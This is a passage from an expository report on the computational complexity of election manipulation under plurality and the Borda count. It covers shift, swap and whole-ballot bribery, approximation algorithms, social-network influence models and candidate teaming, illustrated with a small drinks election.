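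With K = 2 there are six rivals, each 7 points ahead of the target. Suppose the triples are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}. If the outsider buys {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, the target gains 6 points, every rival loses one, and all seven candidates tie. If the outsider buys {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, rival 3 loses two points, rival 6 loses none, and rival 6 wins by a point. Three triples are easy to check by hand, but hundreds of rivals and thousands of triples produce an enormous number of combinations.

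This proof relies on some ballots costing more to change than the budget allows, and on the number of candidates growing. Faliszewski and colleagues later proved NP-hardness even when every voter charges the same flat fee. If the number of candidates is fixed, however, Elkind and colleagues give a polynomial method that considers every possible collection of final ballots. There are at most n^(m!) such collections for n voters and m candidates. The bound is n⁶ for three candidates but n¹²⁰ for five, so the method, though polynomial, quickly becomes impractical as candidates are added.

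### A plan that costs at most twice the minimum

An outsider who can't find the cheapest plan may settle for one that is nearly as cheap. Suppose the cheapest winning plan raises the target k places in total. It gives the target k points and takes at most k from any rival, so no rival can have started more than 2k points ahead. Any plan that raises the target 2k places in total therefore also wins.

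This doesn't yet show that the outsider can win for twice the minimum cost, because the second k shifts may be far more expensive than the first. Elkind and colleagues solve this by having the outsider buy in two rounds. The outsider first buys the cheapest k shifts, which can't cost more than the best plan. Suppose j of them also belong to the best plan. The outsider then buys the cheapest k − j remaining shifts. The best plan contains k − j shifts not yet bought, so the second round can't cost more than the best plan either.

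The two rounds are enough because, after making only the j shared shifts, the outsider could win with k − j more by following the best plan. Any 2(k − j) more shifts would therefore also win, and the two rounds provide exactly that many. The outsider doesn't know k or j in advance but can try every combination.

*Approximation Algorithms for Campaign Management* (Elkind and Faliszewski, 2010) extends the guarantee to every scoring rule and to voters with unequal weights. This version counts points instead of places. If the best plan raises the target's score by g, each rival loses at most g, so any plan that raises the target's score by 2g wins.

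Bredereck and colleagues point out that when prices are convex, the method reduces to repeatedly buying the cheapest available one-place shift until the target wins. For A in the drinks election at unit prices, every shift costs the same, so a careless campaign might begin with the four CBA ballots, on which A passes only B. Even then, it needs at most six shifts, compared with the minimum of four.

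### Getting as close to the minimum as desired

Faliszewski and colleagues improved the factor of 2 to 1 + ε for any positive ε. Their result is a polynomial-time approximation scheme, a family of algorithms whose running time is polynomial for each fixed ε. The simplest version handles the Borda count with unit prices. It tries each number of shifts k from half the largest gap up to the whole gap and skips any k that fails the test on total losses. For each remaining k, it proceeds as follows.

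1. Call a rival dangerous if it leads the target by more than (1 + ε)k. Each dangerous rival has to lose more than εk points. Since k shifts take away only k points altogether, there are fewer than 1/ε dangerous rivals.
2. Find the cheapest shifts that make each dangerous rival lose its original lead minus k. The algorithm goes through the ballots one at a time and keeps a table with the lowest cost of reaching each combination of losses with each number of shifts. At a new ballot, it considers every distance by which the target could move and updates the table. This is dynamic programming. It saves work because two plans with the same number of shifts and the same losses so far have the same future, and only the cheaper one needs to stay in the table.
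3. If this takes more than k shifts, go on to the next k. Otherwise, add shifts on any ballots until there are (1 + ε)k, rounded down. The target's gain is now large enough to overtake the rivals who were not dangerous. (If the target reaches the top of every ballot first, it wins anyway.)

For A in the drinks election, take k = 4 and ε = 0.2. Only C leads A by more than 4.8 points, so C is the only dangerous candidate and has to lose 7 − 4 = 3 points. The cheapest way to do this is to move A past C on three BCA ballots. Rounding 4.8 down to 4 leaves room for one more shift, which can go anywhere. A finishes with 16 points and C with at most 16, so the algorithm finds a winning plan of minimum cost.

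Despite the guarantee, the algorithm isn't always practical. If the best plan needs 1,000 shifts and ε is 0.1, there can be nine dangerous rivals who each have to lose about 111 points. The table then has to cover about 3 × 10¹⁸ combinations of losses.

For unit prices, the same paper avoids the table by using linear programming, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints and permits fractional answers. The algorithm first lets the outsider buy fractions of a shift. A rival counts as dangerous if it leads the target by more than k + √k points, and the limit on total losses means there are at most √k such rivals. At a suitable optimal solution, each dangerous rival accounts for at most one ballot with a fractional shift. The algorithm drops the fractions, which loses the target less than √k points against any dangerous rival, and makes up the difference with √k extra shifts.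 If the best plan needs 1,000 shifts, this method needs at most 1,031, and it runs in polynomial time that does not depend on ε.

Arbitrary prices are harder to handle because one extra point may cost far more than all the earlier ones. The paper's main theorem still gives an approximation scheme for arbitrary prices and every scoring rule, even if different ballots have different scoring vectors. The algorithm guesses which ballots are the most expensive in the best plan and how far the target moves on each, then uses linear programming for the rest. It must guess 8/ε² ballots, or 800 for a 10 per cent margin of error, so the full scheme is impractical to run in that form.

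The linear programming part is more useful on its own. It finds a campaign that costs at most (1 + ε) times the minimum, plus (1 + 1/ε) times the highest price any voter charges. Suppose the cheapest winning campaign costs 10,000 and no voter charges more than 10. With ε = 0.03, the campaign it finds costs at most about 10,640, a little over 6 per cent above the minimum. The guarantee is weak only if a few very expensive ballots account for much of the cost.

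### When an exact answer is within reach

Shift bribery can be solved exactly and efficiently, without approximation, if the right feature of the problem is small. Bredereck and colleagues examined which features make it fixed-parameter tractable in this way. The table gives the results for Borda. "Hard" means that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists unless FPT, the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems, equals W[1], a class that contains it.

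| Small quantity | Unit prices | All-or-nothing prices |
|---|---|---|
| One-place shifts needed | tractable | tractable |
| Ballots changed | hard | hard |
| Budget | tractable | hard |
| Voters | hard | tractable |
| Candidates | tractable | tractable |

If t one-place shifts are enough, only rivals who lead the target by more than t points matter, and there are at most t of them. Ballots on which the target moves the same distance past the same ones of these rivals are interchangeable except for price, so the outsider needs to consider only the t cheapest of each kind. The search therefore stays small however many voters there are. Faliszewski and colleagues later reduced the part of the running time that depends on t to 2^O(t), so each extra shift multiplies that part by at most a constant.

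Limiting the number of ballots the outsider can change doesn't make the problem easier in the same way. The outsider still has to solve the covering problem by choosing a few ballots out of many that together cover all the strong rivals.

A small budget narrows the search mainly at unit prices, while a small number of voters narrows it mainly with flat fees. At unit prices, a budget of 5 allows only five one-place shifts, but with flat fees it might pay for moving the target past a hundred rivals on each of five ballots. If there are only ten voters, flat fees leave just 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, since the target either goes to the top of a ballot or stays put. At unit prices, the outsider also has to decide how far to move the target on each ballot, and with many candidates that choice is enough to make the problem hard.

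When prices are convex and the number of candidates is small, Bredereck and colleagues found neither a fixed-parameter algorithm nor a proof of hardness. Two voters with identical rankings may then have quite different price lists, so an algorithm can't treat them as a group.

The covering proof left open whether Borda shift bribery is easy to solve exactly when every step has the same price. The hardness results for unit prices imply that it isn't, unless FPT = W[1], because a method that solved every case in polynomial time would also be a fixed-parameter method for any parameter.

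### Stopping a candidate is easier

In the destructive campaign studied in *Algorithms for Destructive Shift Bribery* (Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski, 2018), the outsider pays to move a target candidate down the ballots and succeeds if the target is no longer the sole winner. The paper explains that allowing only upward shifts would make little sense for this aim, because raising the winner under a monotonic rule can't make it lose.

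They prove that this problem is in P for both plurality and the Borda count. The outsider needs only one rival to catch the target, and can try each rival in turn. For each rival, the algorithm goes through the ballots and records the lowest cost of reducing the target's lead by 1 point, 2 points and so on. It doesn't matter if other candidates also overtake the target, so the algorithm can ignore their scores and the covering problem doesn't arise.

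At unit prices, the outsider must spend at least 3 to stop C from winning the Borda count in the drinks election. C leads B by 5 points, and moving C behind B on three ballots puts B ahead by 17 to 16. Moving C behind A instead would take four shifts, because C leads A by 7. Under plurality, one shift stops A from winning alone, because changing one ACB ballot to CAB leaves all three drinks with 5 votes.

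Destructive attacks can be hard to compute under some rules. *Shift Bribery over Social Networks* reports that the constructive and destructive problems are both NP-complete for several rules that eliminate candidates in rounds, including Hare (also called the Alternative Vote).

### Paying for other changes to the ballot

In swap bribery, the outsider can pay a voter to swap any two adjacent candidates, whether or not one of them is the target. Each voter has a price for each pair of candidates. Shift bribery is the special case in which every swap that doesn't raise the target is too expensive.

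Elkind and colleagues show that the problem remains in P for plurality. The cheapest way to put a candidate first on a ballot is to swap that candidate past everyone ranked above, so each ballot has one price per candidate. The outsider can now also take first place from a strong rival and give it to a weak one, which may be cheaper than giving it to the target.

Swap bribery for Borda is NP-complete and much harder to approximate than shift bribery. The proof builds on another NP-complete problem for Borda, which is to decide whether the target could win under some completion of partly known rankings. Swapping two candidates is free if the voter's partial ranking leaves their order open, and costs 1 otherwise. The target can then win at no cost exactly when a suitable completion exists. An algorithm that always came even within a factor of 1,000 of the minimum cost would have to find a free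 plan whenever one existed, since any multiple of zero is zero, and would therefore solve the NP-complete problem. But this argument depends on free swaps, which a real campaign would seldom encounter.

In whole-ballot bribery, the outsider pays a voter once and dictates the entire ranking. In the Borda example, the outsider has to move A to the top of three ballots to make A win with flat-fee shifts, but only two ballots are needed if the outsider can rewrite them completely. Turning two CBA ballots into ABC gives A 16 points, C 15 and B 14, because C drops to last place as A rises to first.

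Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, introduced this version. For plurality it is in P, even if some voters have more votes than others, but it becomes NP-complete when voters have both unequal weights and individual prices. To see why, suppose there are two candidates, every voter supports the rival, and a shareholder with w votes charges w dollars. An outsider whose budget is half the total can produce a tie only if some group of shareholders holds exactly half the votes. Deciding whether such a group exists is a classic NP-complete problem. With two candidates, moving the target to first place is the only possible change, so shift bribery is just as hard here. Plurality is therefore easy to attack optimally only if the votes are equal or the prices are. (The shareholder example is still manageable if the holdings are modest numbers,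 because the outsider can list every total that some group could reach.)

*Approximability of Manipulating Elections*, by Brelsford, Faliszewski and colleagues, proves that whole-ballot bribery under the Borda count is NP-complete even when all votes count equally and have the same price. It also shows that when voters have individual prices, no polynomial-time algorithm comes close to the best attack unless P = NP. The paper measures an attack by how much it improves the target's margin over its strongest rival for a given budget.

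Keller, Hassidim and Hazon (2018), in *Approximating Bribery in Scoring Rules*, get a result more favourable to the outsider by counting bribed voters instead. If bribing k voters is enough to win, their algorithm efficiently finds a way to win by bribing at most k + Õ(√k), where Õ omits logarithmic factors. As k grows, the extra voters become a negligible share of the total number bribed. The two results are compatible because Brelsford and colleagues hold the outsider to a strict budget, while Keller and colleagues let the outsider slightly exceed it. Keller, Hassidim and Hazon (2019), in *Approximating Weighted and Priced Bribery in Scoring Rules*, extended the approach to voters with different weights and prices.

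Destructive whole-ballot bribery is computationally easy for Borda, at least when all votes have the same weight and price. The outsider picks a rival to the target candidate, works out how much changing each ballot to rank the rival first and the target last would shrink the target's lead over that rival, and buys the ballots that would shrink it most.

Bribery under Borda is also NP-hard when the election fills a parliament and the outsider wants to help a coalition of parties. *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (2025) shows this for whole-ballot, shift and swap bribery in a system where parties below a threshold get no seats.

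### Does NP-hardness protect the Borda count?

The difficulty of computing the cheapest plan offers little protection against shift bribery, because a campaign rarely needs the cheapest one. If each shift costs one unit and the minimum is 1,000 shifts, a polynomial-time method finds a plan that uses at most 1,031. Brelsford and colleagues consider an approximation algorithm stronger evidence that a problem is easy in practice than a proof that most random cases are easy. The algorithm's guarantee covers every profile, whereas a proof about most cases leaves open that the outsider might face one of the rare hard ones.

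The hard cases also look unlike most elections, since they arise only when many rivals are all far ahead of the target. If only two rivals lead by more than the number of shifts in the plan, the dynamic programme has to track only those two rivals' losses. Even if each has to lose up to 1,000 points, there are only about a million combinations, which a computer can handle easily, and the resulting plan is exactly optimal.

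An outsider whose budget barely covers the cheapest plan may still fail to find it, and the algorithms with the best guarantees for irregular prices require enormous computations when a few ballots dominate the cost. Studies also usually assume that the outsider has perfect information, which is a stronger assumption for Borda than for plurality. Under plurality, the outsider needs to know whom each voter ranks first and what that voter would charge to put the target there. Borda also requires knowing which rivals stand just above the target on each ballot, and few polls collect that much detail.

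A plan that is easy to find may still require many shifts, as the drinks election shows. The table gives the smallest number of one-place shifts that each drink needs to win.

| Target | Plurality: to tie | Plurality: to win alone | Borda: to tie or win alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Changing the plurality winner takes one or two shifts, and changing the Borda winner takes three or four. The difference comes from the margins. A leads by only one vote under plurality, while C leads by 5 points under Borda, and a one-place shift can close that gap by at most 2. The computational hardness of Borda plays no part, because with three candidates the shifts are easy to find under either rule.

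## What changes when persuaded voters influence their friends?

In the plans so far, the outsider has to bring about every shift directly. If persuaded voters pass the message on, approaching one voter can change many ballots. For example, making A win the Borda count in the drinks election takes four one-place shifts on BCA ballots. If one BCA voter can persuade three others, the outsider has to approach only that voter. The voters whom the outsider approaches directly are the seeds, and the seed budget is the maximum number of seeds the outsider can use.

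### A message that spreads by chance

Wilder and Vorobeychik study plurality elections with the independent cascade, a model from research on viral marketing. Voters are connected by one-way links, each with a probability that the message passes along it. When the message reaches a voter, that voter gets one chance to pass it along each outgoing link. The process continues until nobody new receives it. Every voter it reaches moves the target candidate up one place, except those who already rank the target first, who may still pass the message on.

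A simpler way to describe the same process is to toss a weighted coin for every link in advance and delete the links that fail. The message then reaches exactly those voters who are connected to a seed by a path of remaining links. A campaign can estimate what a set of seeds would achieve by simulating this many times and averaging the results.

Since the target rises only one place, a plurality campaign gains votes only from people who already rank the target second. Under the Borda count, which Wilder and Vorobeychik do not study, the target would gain a point from everyone the same message reaches except those who already rank the target first.

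Suppose the six ACB voters in the drinks election talk only to each other, and a message favouring B reaches all six. B then wins the Borda count with 20 points to C's 13 and A's 12. Under plurality, B gains no votes however much A's supporters talk to each other.

### The Linear Threshold Ranking model

In Corò and colleagues' Linear Threshold Ranking model, a voter responds to the combined influence of their friends rather than to each friend separately.

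1. Each link from voter u to voter v has a weight bᵤᵥ between 0 and 1, which measures u's influence on v. The weights of all links into v add up to at most 1.
2. Each voter v has a random threshold tᵥ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A high threshold makes a voter hard to influence.
3. The outsider chooses at most B seeds, who become active at once. In each later round, a voter becomes active if the links from active friends have a total weight of at least tᵥ. The spread stops when a round adds nobody.
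4. Let W be the final weight of the links from v's active friends, and let r be the target's position on v's ballot. If v is active, the target rises by

min(r − 1, ⌊α(r) · W / tᵥ⌋) places.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and the minimum keeps the target from moving past first place. The rate α(r), between 0 and 1, sets how readily voters move the target from position r. For instance, it can make the last step to the top harder than a step up from the bottom.

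Suppose a voter ranks the target fifth, has a rate of 0.5, and has active friends whose weights total 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the voter becomes active and passes the message on but does not move the target, because 0.5 × 0.6/0.5 is 0.6, which is less than one place. With a threshold of 0.2 the target rises one place, and with 0.1 it rises three. With 0.05 the formula gives six places, but only four are available, so the target goes to the top.

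### Choosing the seeds one at a time

There are about 2 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 15 seeds from 1,461 voters, the size of one network in the simulations below. A greedy algorithm avoids checking them all. It picks the seed that adds most to the target's expected score, then the seed that adds most given the first, and so on until the budget runs out.

The method works well here because the expected score has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Write F(S) for the target's expected score with seed set S. If T contains every seed in S and perhaps more, then for any further voter x

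F(S ∪ {x}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {x}) − F(T).

The proof replaces the thresholds with a random network. Each voter keeps at most one incoming link, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight. A new seed adds only the voters whom no earlier seed reaches, so the more seeds there already are, the fewer voters a new one can add. For each voter reached, a random draw then determines how far the target rises. The odds depend on the target's position, not on who the seeds are. The expected gain in score is therefore a weighted count of the voters reached, which also has diminishing returns. The scoring rule affects only the weights, so the same proof covers plurality, the Borda count and the rules between them.

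Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the largest possible gain in the target's score. Corò and colleagues prove a guarantee for the change in margin over the strongest rival of ⅓(1 − 1/e), about 21 per cent, in constructive campaigns and ½(1 − 1/e), about 32 per cent, in destructive ones. Wilder and Vorobeychik had already obtained the same two factors for plurality, according to Abouei Mehrizi and D'Angelo.

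The constructive figure is lower than it needs to be. When only the target rises, no rival gains points, so the margin over the strongest rival grows by at least the target's own gain. It grows by at most twice that gain, because the rival who was strongest at the start loses no more than the target gains. A seed set with 63 per cent of the best possible gain therefore has at least half of 63 per cent of the best possible change in margin, the same 32 per cent as in the destructive case. (This short argument is this report's own.)

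These guarantees don't cover the chance of winning, which does not have diminishing returns. Suppose the drinks voters never talk to each other and a campaign for B approaches CBA voters under plurality. The first seed produces a tie with A at 6 votes each, which Wilder and Vorobeychik count as a failure, so B's chance of winning stays at zero. The second seed makes B win, which raises that chance to one.

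Wilder and Vorobeychik prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best chance of winning, even with two candidates and messages that always pass. When messages always pass, every seed set makes a win either certain or impossible. A method that guaranteed even 1 per cent of the best chance would therefore find a winning set whenever one existed, which is an NP-hard problem. Their algorithm maximises the expected change in margin, counting the change only up to a cap. It tries many caps and keeps the seed set with the best estimated chance of winning.

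Elections for several seats raise a similar difficulty, because a party's message may win its candidates thousands of points without moving any of them past a rival for a seat. Abouei Mehrizi and D'Angelo show that it is NP-hard to approximate the largest possible gain in seats within any factor.

### Which voters are worth reaching

The model also lets us calculate how much one voter is worth under each rule. The following derivation is this report's own, though its probabilities match those of the die rolls in the proof by Corò and colleagues.

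Suppose a voter who is not a seed ranks the target r-th and has active friends with total weight W. The voter becomes active if the threshold t is at most W, so among voters who do become active, t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and W. The target rises at least k places if αW/t ≥ k, that is, if t ≤ αW/k. The chance of this is (αW/k)/W = α/k. The friends' weight cancels out. It affects whether the message reaches the voter, but not how far the target then rises. (The argument ignores the extra weight from friends whom this voter activates in turn.)

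Under plurality, the target gains a vote only by rising all r − 1 places, which has probability α/(r − 1). Under the Borda count, each place is worth a point, so the expected gain is the sum of the chances of rising at least one place, at least two, and so on:

α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(r − 1)).

The table gives these gains for a constant rate α. The last two columns divide them by the standard deviation of the margin on one random ballot with ten candidates, so that the two rules can be compared.

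| Target's position | Plurality: votes | Borda: points | Plurality: deviations | Borda: deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1.00α | 1.00α | 2.24α | 0.23α |
| 3rd | 0.50α | 1.50α | 1.12α | 0.35α |
| 5th | 0.25α | 2.08α | 0.56α | 0.49α |
| 6th | 0.20α | 2.28α | 0.45α | 0.53α |
| 10th | 0.11α | 2.83α | 0.25α | 0.66α |

Under plurality, a campaign should look for voters who already rank its candidate second. With ten candidates, reaching one such voter is worth as much as reaching nine who rank the candidate last. Under the Borda count, a campaign should prefer voters who rank its candidate low, since reaching one who ranks the candidate tenth is worth 2.83 times as much as reaching one who ranks the candidate second.

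That advice for Borda depends on the rate being the same for committed opponents and near-supporters. Opponents may well resist the message more, and if their rate is below about 35 per cent of the near-supporters' rate, near-supporters become the better choice under Borda too. Under plurality, greater resistance among opponents only strengthens the case for near-supporters.

The effect of reaching a voter also depends on where the strongest rival stands on that voter's ballot. In the drinks election at a rate of 1, a campaign for B under Borda has to catch C. Reaching an ACB voter closes the gap by 2.5 points on average, because B always passes C and has an even chance of passing A as well. Reaching a CBA voter closes it by 2. Under plurality, the rival is A, and reaching either kind of voter closes the gap by one vote on average. Reaching a CBA voter always closes it by one vote, while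 reaching an ACB voter closes it by two votes half the time and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

Suppose there are ten candidates and the outsider cannot choose voters by how they rank the target, so that the target is equally likely to stand anywhere on the ballot of a voter whom the message reaches. The average gain is then 0.63α standard deviations under plurality and 0.45α under the Borda count. The message should therefore still do more under plurality, although the advantage is much smaller than for voters who rank the target second.

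### The simulations

Corò and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm on four real networks with invented voters:

- *facebook*, the contacts of ten Facebook users, with 2,888 people;
- *irvine*, messages among 1,899 students at the University of California, Irvine;
- *netscience*, collaborations among 1,461 researchers who study networks;
- *polblogs*, links among 1,224 blogs about American politics.

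They gave the links random weights and the voters random rankings of 2, 5 or 10 candidates. They tried budgets of 5, 10 and 15 seeds and constant rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. For each setting, they drew ten sets of rankings and ran the campaign 20 times on each, for a total of 43,200 runs across both rules. The table shows the percentage of runs the target won with ten candidates and 15 seeds.

| Network | Rate 0.1: plurality, Borda | Rate 0.5: plurality, Borda | Rate 1: plurality, Borda |
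|---|---|---|---|
| *facebook* | 97, 84 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| *irvine* | 62, 46 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| *netscience* | 24, 14 | 53, 32 | 97, 66 |
| *polblogs* | 48, 28 | 100, 99 | 100, 100 |

At the higher rates, the campaign nearly always succeeds on three of the networks, and the choice of rule hardly matters. The exception is *netscience*, which consists of 267 separate pieces, so 15 seeds can't reach most of it. The gap between the rules is widest there.

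With two candidates, plurality and Borda are the same rule. Of the 72 settings with five or ten candidates, the target won more often under plurality in 37 and equally often under both rules in 29, where its success rates all round to 100 per cent. It won more often under Borda in only six, by 4 to 9 percentage points. These were *netscience* and *polblogs* with five candidates and a rate of 0.1, at each of the three budgets.

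Those six exceptions are probably due to chance. The 20 runs on each set of rankings share the same starting margins, so each percentage reflects closer to ten independent elections than 200. In these settings, the success rate varies so much between sets of rankings that its standard error is about 14 percentage points. The same uncertainty applies to single comparisons that favour plurality, such as 97 against 66, but the consistent direction across the networks is harder to dismiss as chance.

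### Why larger Borda margins do not mean easier victories

In the *netscience* runs with ten candidates, 15 seeds and a rate of 1, the target finished an average of 25 votes ahead under plurality and 49 points ahead under Borda, but it won less often under Borda. The Borda margin varied far more between sets of rankings, with a standard deviation of 85 points against 13 votes for plurality. The average margin was almost two standard deviations above zero under plurality, so losses were rare, but only 0.6 above zero under Borda.

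The starting deficits were also larger. With 5 seeds and a rate of 0.1, a campaign that barely affects this network, the target trailed by 14 votes under plurality and 108 points under Borda. The strongest campaign improved the margin by 39 votes under plurality, or 2.9 times the deficit, and by 157 points under Borda, or 1.5 times the deficit.

The simulated Borda gains are, however, smaller than the model's formula implies. With two candidates, each voter reached adds α to the margin on average, so the number of voters the campaign reached can be roughly estimated from the published two-candidate margins. With ten candidates, each voter reached should add about 0.31α votes under plurality and 2.14α points under Borda. The plurality margins are within 4 per cent of this prediction on all four networks, but the Borda margins grow by only 60 to 69 per cent of the predicted amount.

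The paper does not discuss the discrepancy. One possible cause, though this is a guess, is that the simulated voters moved the target one place less than the formula allows whenever it fell short of the top. That would reduce the Borda gain to 68 per cent. With the full predicted gain, the average Borda margin on *netscience* would have been about 160 points instead of 49, nearly two standard deviations above zero, just as under plurality. The simulations may therefore exaggerate how much safer Borda is. An attacker still gains more on average under plurality, 0.63α against 0.45α, but the difference is smaller than the headline result suggests.

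Random rankings limit the evidence in other ways. They produce almost tied elections (a deficit of 14 votes is less than 1 per cent of the *netscience* electorate), and a campaign that overturns one might fail against a popular front-runner. They also scatter each candidate's supporters evenly over the network, whereas real friends often agree. If the people who rank the target second cluster together, a plurality campaign could reach many of them from a few seeds, but if they are cut off from each other, it would waste much of its effort on voters who cannot help.

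The greedy algorithm also needs every ranking and every link weight, which Corò and colleagues acknowledge aren't available and would have to be estimated. An error in the lower half of a ballot would make a Borda campaign misjudge that voter's value, while a plurality campaign most needs to know which voters rank the target second.

### When the outsider does not know the rankings

Abouei Mehrizi, Cruciani and colleagues (2019), in *Election Control through Social Influence with Unknown Preferences*, replace each voter's known ranking with a probability of voting for each candidate. If a voter's active friends have total weight W, the target's probability p becomes (p + W)/(1 + W). For example, active friends of total weight 0.5 would raise a voter's chance of supporting the target from 20 to 47 per cent. The model covers only a single vote, so it applies to plurality but not to Borda, which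 needs a full ranking.

The analysis covers two versions of the problem. In the first, only active voters change their minds. Finding good seeds is then at least as hard as finding the group of k people with the most links among themselves, a problem for which no good approximation is known. If the Unique Games with Small Set Expansion conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee any constant fraction of the best change in margin. In the second version, voters also shift slightly when friends influence them too little to make them active. The greedy method then guarantees ⅙(1 − 1/e), about 11 per cent, of the best change in margin.

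The difficulty of the first version may matter little in practice. In preliminary experiments by Abouei Mehrizi and colleagues, it seemed to arise only in artificial networks. They also ran simulations in which voters' leanings reflected those of their neighbours, which is more realistic than random rankings. In a network of 105 political books, which stood in for voters, five seeds put the liberal candidate ahead of the conservative in the first version, and one seed was enough in the second. Among the 1,224 political blogs, ten seeds were not enough in the first version, but five were enough in the second.

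### When opinions change gradually

Diminishing returns come from the model of influence, not from the scoring rule. *Voting-based Opinion Maximization* (Saha, Ke and colleagues, 2022) shows how a different model removes them. Each voter holds an opinion of each candidate between 0 and 1 and ranks the candidates by these numbers. In every round, voters average their friends' opinions with their own original opinion, and stubborn voters give their original opinion more weight. A seed's opinion of the target stays at 1 throughout.

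In one of their examples, a voter rates the target at 0.60 and its only rival at 0.78. One seed would raise the target to 0.75 and another would raise it to 0.65, so neither alone changes the voter's ranking. Both together raise it to 0.80, and the target gains a vote. The second seed therefore adds more after the first than it would alone, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. With two candidates, the plurality and Borda scores coincide, so the example applies to both. In Linear Threshold Ranking, the random thresholds smooth out such jumps, because a little more influence always slightly increases the chance that the target rises in a voter's ranking.

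Saha and colleagues therefore use upper and lower bounds on the score that do have diminishing returns, which gives a guarantee weaker than 63 per cent. They also applied the method to the 2022 presidential election of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. In a network of 63,910 researchers, 100 seeds raised the simulated support for Joseph Konstan from 21.8 to 72.7 per cent. Three quarters of the researchers who changed sides were about equally far from both candidates in the network.

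The case study used real researchers and co-authorships, but not real votes. It inferred the researchers' opinions from how similar their papers were to the candidates' papers, and did not send them any messages. It also can't show how plurality and Borda differ, because the two rules choose the same winner when there are only two candidates.

Other work shows that the positive results are sensitive to the model. *Election Manipulation on Social Networks* (2019) finds that choosing seeds can be hard even when the voters form a single line, and that most of the usual algorithms can fail badly on very simple networks. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) proves that when voters average their friends' views, moving the median opinion is also hard to approximate, though exact solutions exist for networks with a strict hierarchy.

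*Speaking of Opinions* (2026) compared ways of modelling two rival campaigns on one network. A campaign can approach the same people as its opponent (shadowing) or those people's direct contacts (shielding). Voters in the paper choose between only two opinions, so the work has no bearing on the choice between plurality and Borda.

### Paying voters who have followers

*Shift Bribery over Social Networks* again considers an outsider who buys shifts on particular ballots, but here each purchase also affects the voter's contacts. If the outsider pays to move the target s places on one ballot, the target also moves s × w places on the ballot of any contact connected to that voter by a link of weight w. Shifts from several contacts add up. The influence reaches only direct contacts and is not random.

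Even this limited spread makes the problem NP-complete when there are two candidates and each voter costs one unit. Without a network, that case is trivial because the outsider just buys as many votes as the target needs to win. With two candidates, plurality and Borda both give one point for first place and none for second, so the difficulty comes entirely from the network.

The proof uses the dominating set problem, which asks whether k people in a network can be chosen so that everyone else is a direct contact of at least one of them. It treats the n people in the network as voters who prefer the rival, and adds n − 1 isolated voters who also prefer the rival. The target needs n of the 2n − 1 votes, and the outsider can pay k voters. Paying an isolated voter gains only one vote, so the outsider never does worse by instead paying someone in the network who is neither paid nor a direct contact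 of a paid voter. The target can therefore win exactly when the network has such a set of k people.

A small budget does not make the search manageable in general. The problem is W[2]-hard with the budget as the parameter, which is strong evidence against a fixed-parameter algorithm. But some simple networks allow efficient methods.

| Network | Setting | What the outsider does |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone influences everyone equally | any number of candidates, plurality | pays the cheapest voter |
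| A strict order in which each voter influences all later ones | two candidates | pays the first voter who does not yet support the target |
| Separate groups whose members all influence each other | two candidates | chooses which groups to buy and pays the cheapest member of each |
| A one-way chain | any number of candidates, majority of first places | works along the chain, keeping track of votes and money |
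| A nearly tree-like network | two candidates | solves small overlapping parts and combines them |

The first case requires equal link weights. If the weights can differ, the problem is NP-complete even when everyone is connected to everyone else. It is also NP-complete for networks with two layers, such as influencers and followers.

With equal weights of 1, the method for the first case also works for Borda, because the target moves by the same number of places on every ballot and the outsider can try each number. If all fifteen drinks voters influenced each other in this way, one unit would make B win under plurality by 9 votes to 6, or make A win under Borda with 21 points to C's 14 and B's 10. The network removes most of Borda's protection here, since without it the plurality campaign needs two units and the Borda campaign needs four.

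These examples assume that persuaded voters change their friends' rankings. Corò and colleagues cite one large test with actual voters, in which Facebook users received messages encouraging them to vote in the 2010 US congressional elections. The messages influenced the behaviour of millions of people. But the test measured whether people voted, not how they ranked the candidates, so it is better evidence that an outsider can change who votes than that a message can move a candidate up the ballot.

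## How do added or removed candidates and voters change the result?

An outsider who cannot change voters' opinions can still use control, which means changing who stands or who votes. Adding a candidate changes the ballots even when every voter's opinions stay the same, because the new candidate takes a place on each ballot and moves every candidate ranked below it down by one.

Under plurality, an added candidate affects the scores only through ballots that rank it first. On each of these, the voter's previous favourite loses a point to the newcomer, and the other scores stay the same. Under the Borda count, every candidate ranked above the newcomer on a ballot gains a point, because each now has one more rival below, while those ranked below it keep their points. A newcomer can therefore change the winner of a Borda election without being anyone's first choice.

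### Vote-splitting and teaming

In the drinks election (six ACB ballots, five BCA and four CBA), A wins under plurality with 6 votes to B's 5 and C's 4. Suppose the host adds a second brand of milk, A', which everybody ranks next to A. If two of the ACB voters prefer A' to A, A drops to 4 votes, A' gets 2, and B wins with 5, even though nobody has changed how they rank A, B and C. This is called vote-splitting, where similar candidates divide the first-place votes that one of them would have received alone.

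If the other thirteen voters put A' directly below A, the Borda totals are C 28, A 25, B 23 and A' 14. C still wins, but its lead over A falls from 7 points to 3. A' made A lose the plurality election, but it helps A under the Borda count because A gains a point on each of the thirteen ballots that rank A' below it.

A campaign for B can use the same effect. Suppose it enters a second beer, B', which all fifteen voters rank directly below B. B gains a point on every ballot, while C gains one only on the ten ballots that rank C above B, so the two tie at 29 points. With a second copy, B wins by 44 to 39. The plurality count stays at 6, 5 and 4 throughout, because no voter ranks either copy first. Running similar candidates together to help one of them win is called teaming.

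Teaming can even elect A, which loses to both B and C head to head. Adding two copies of A directly below it on every ballot gives A 42 points, C 37 and B 32, so A wins even though C is still the Condorcet winner. The Borda count never places a Condorcet loser ahead of a Condorcet winner, but A is no longer a Condorcet loser because it beats its own copies.

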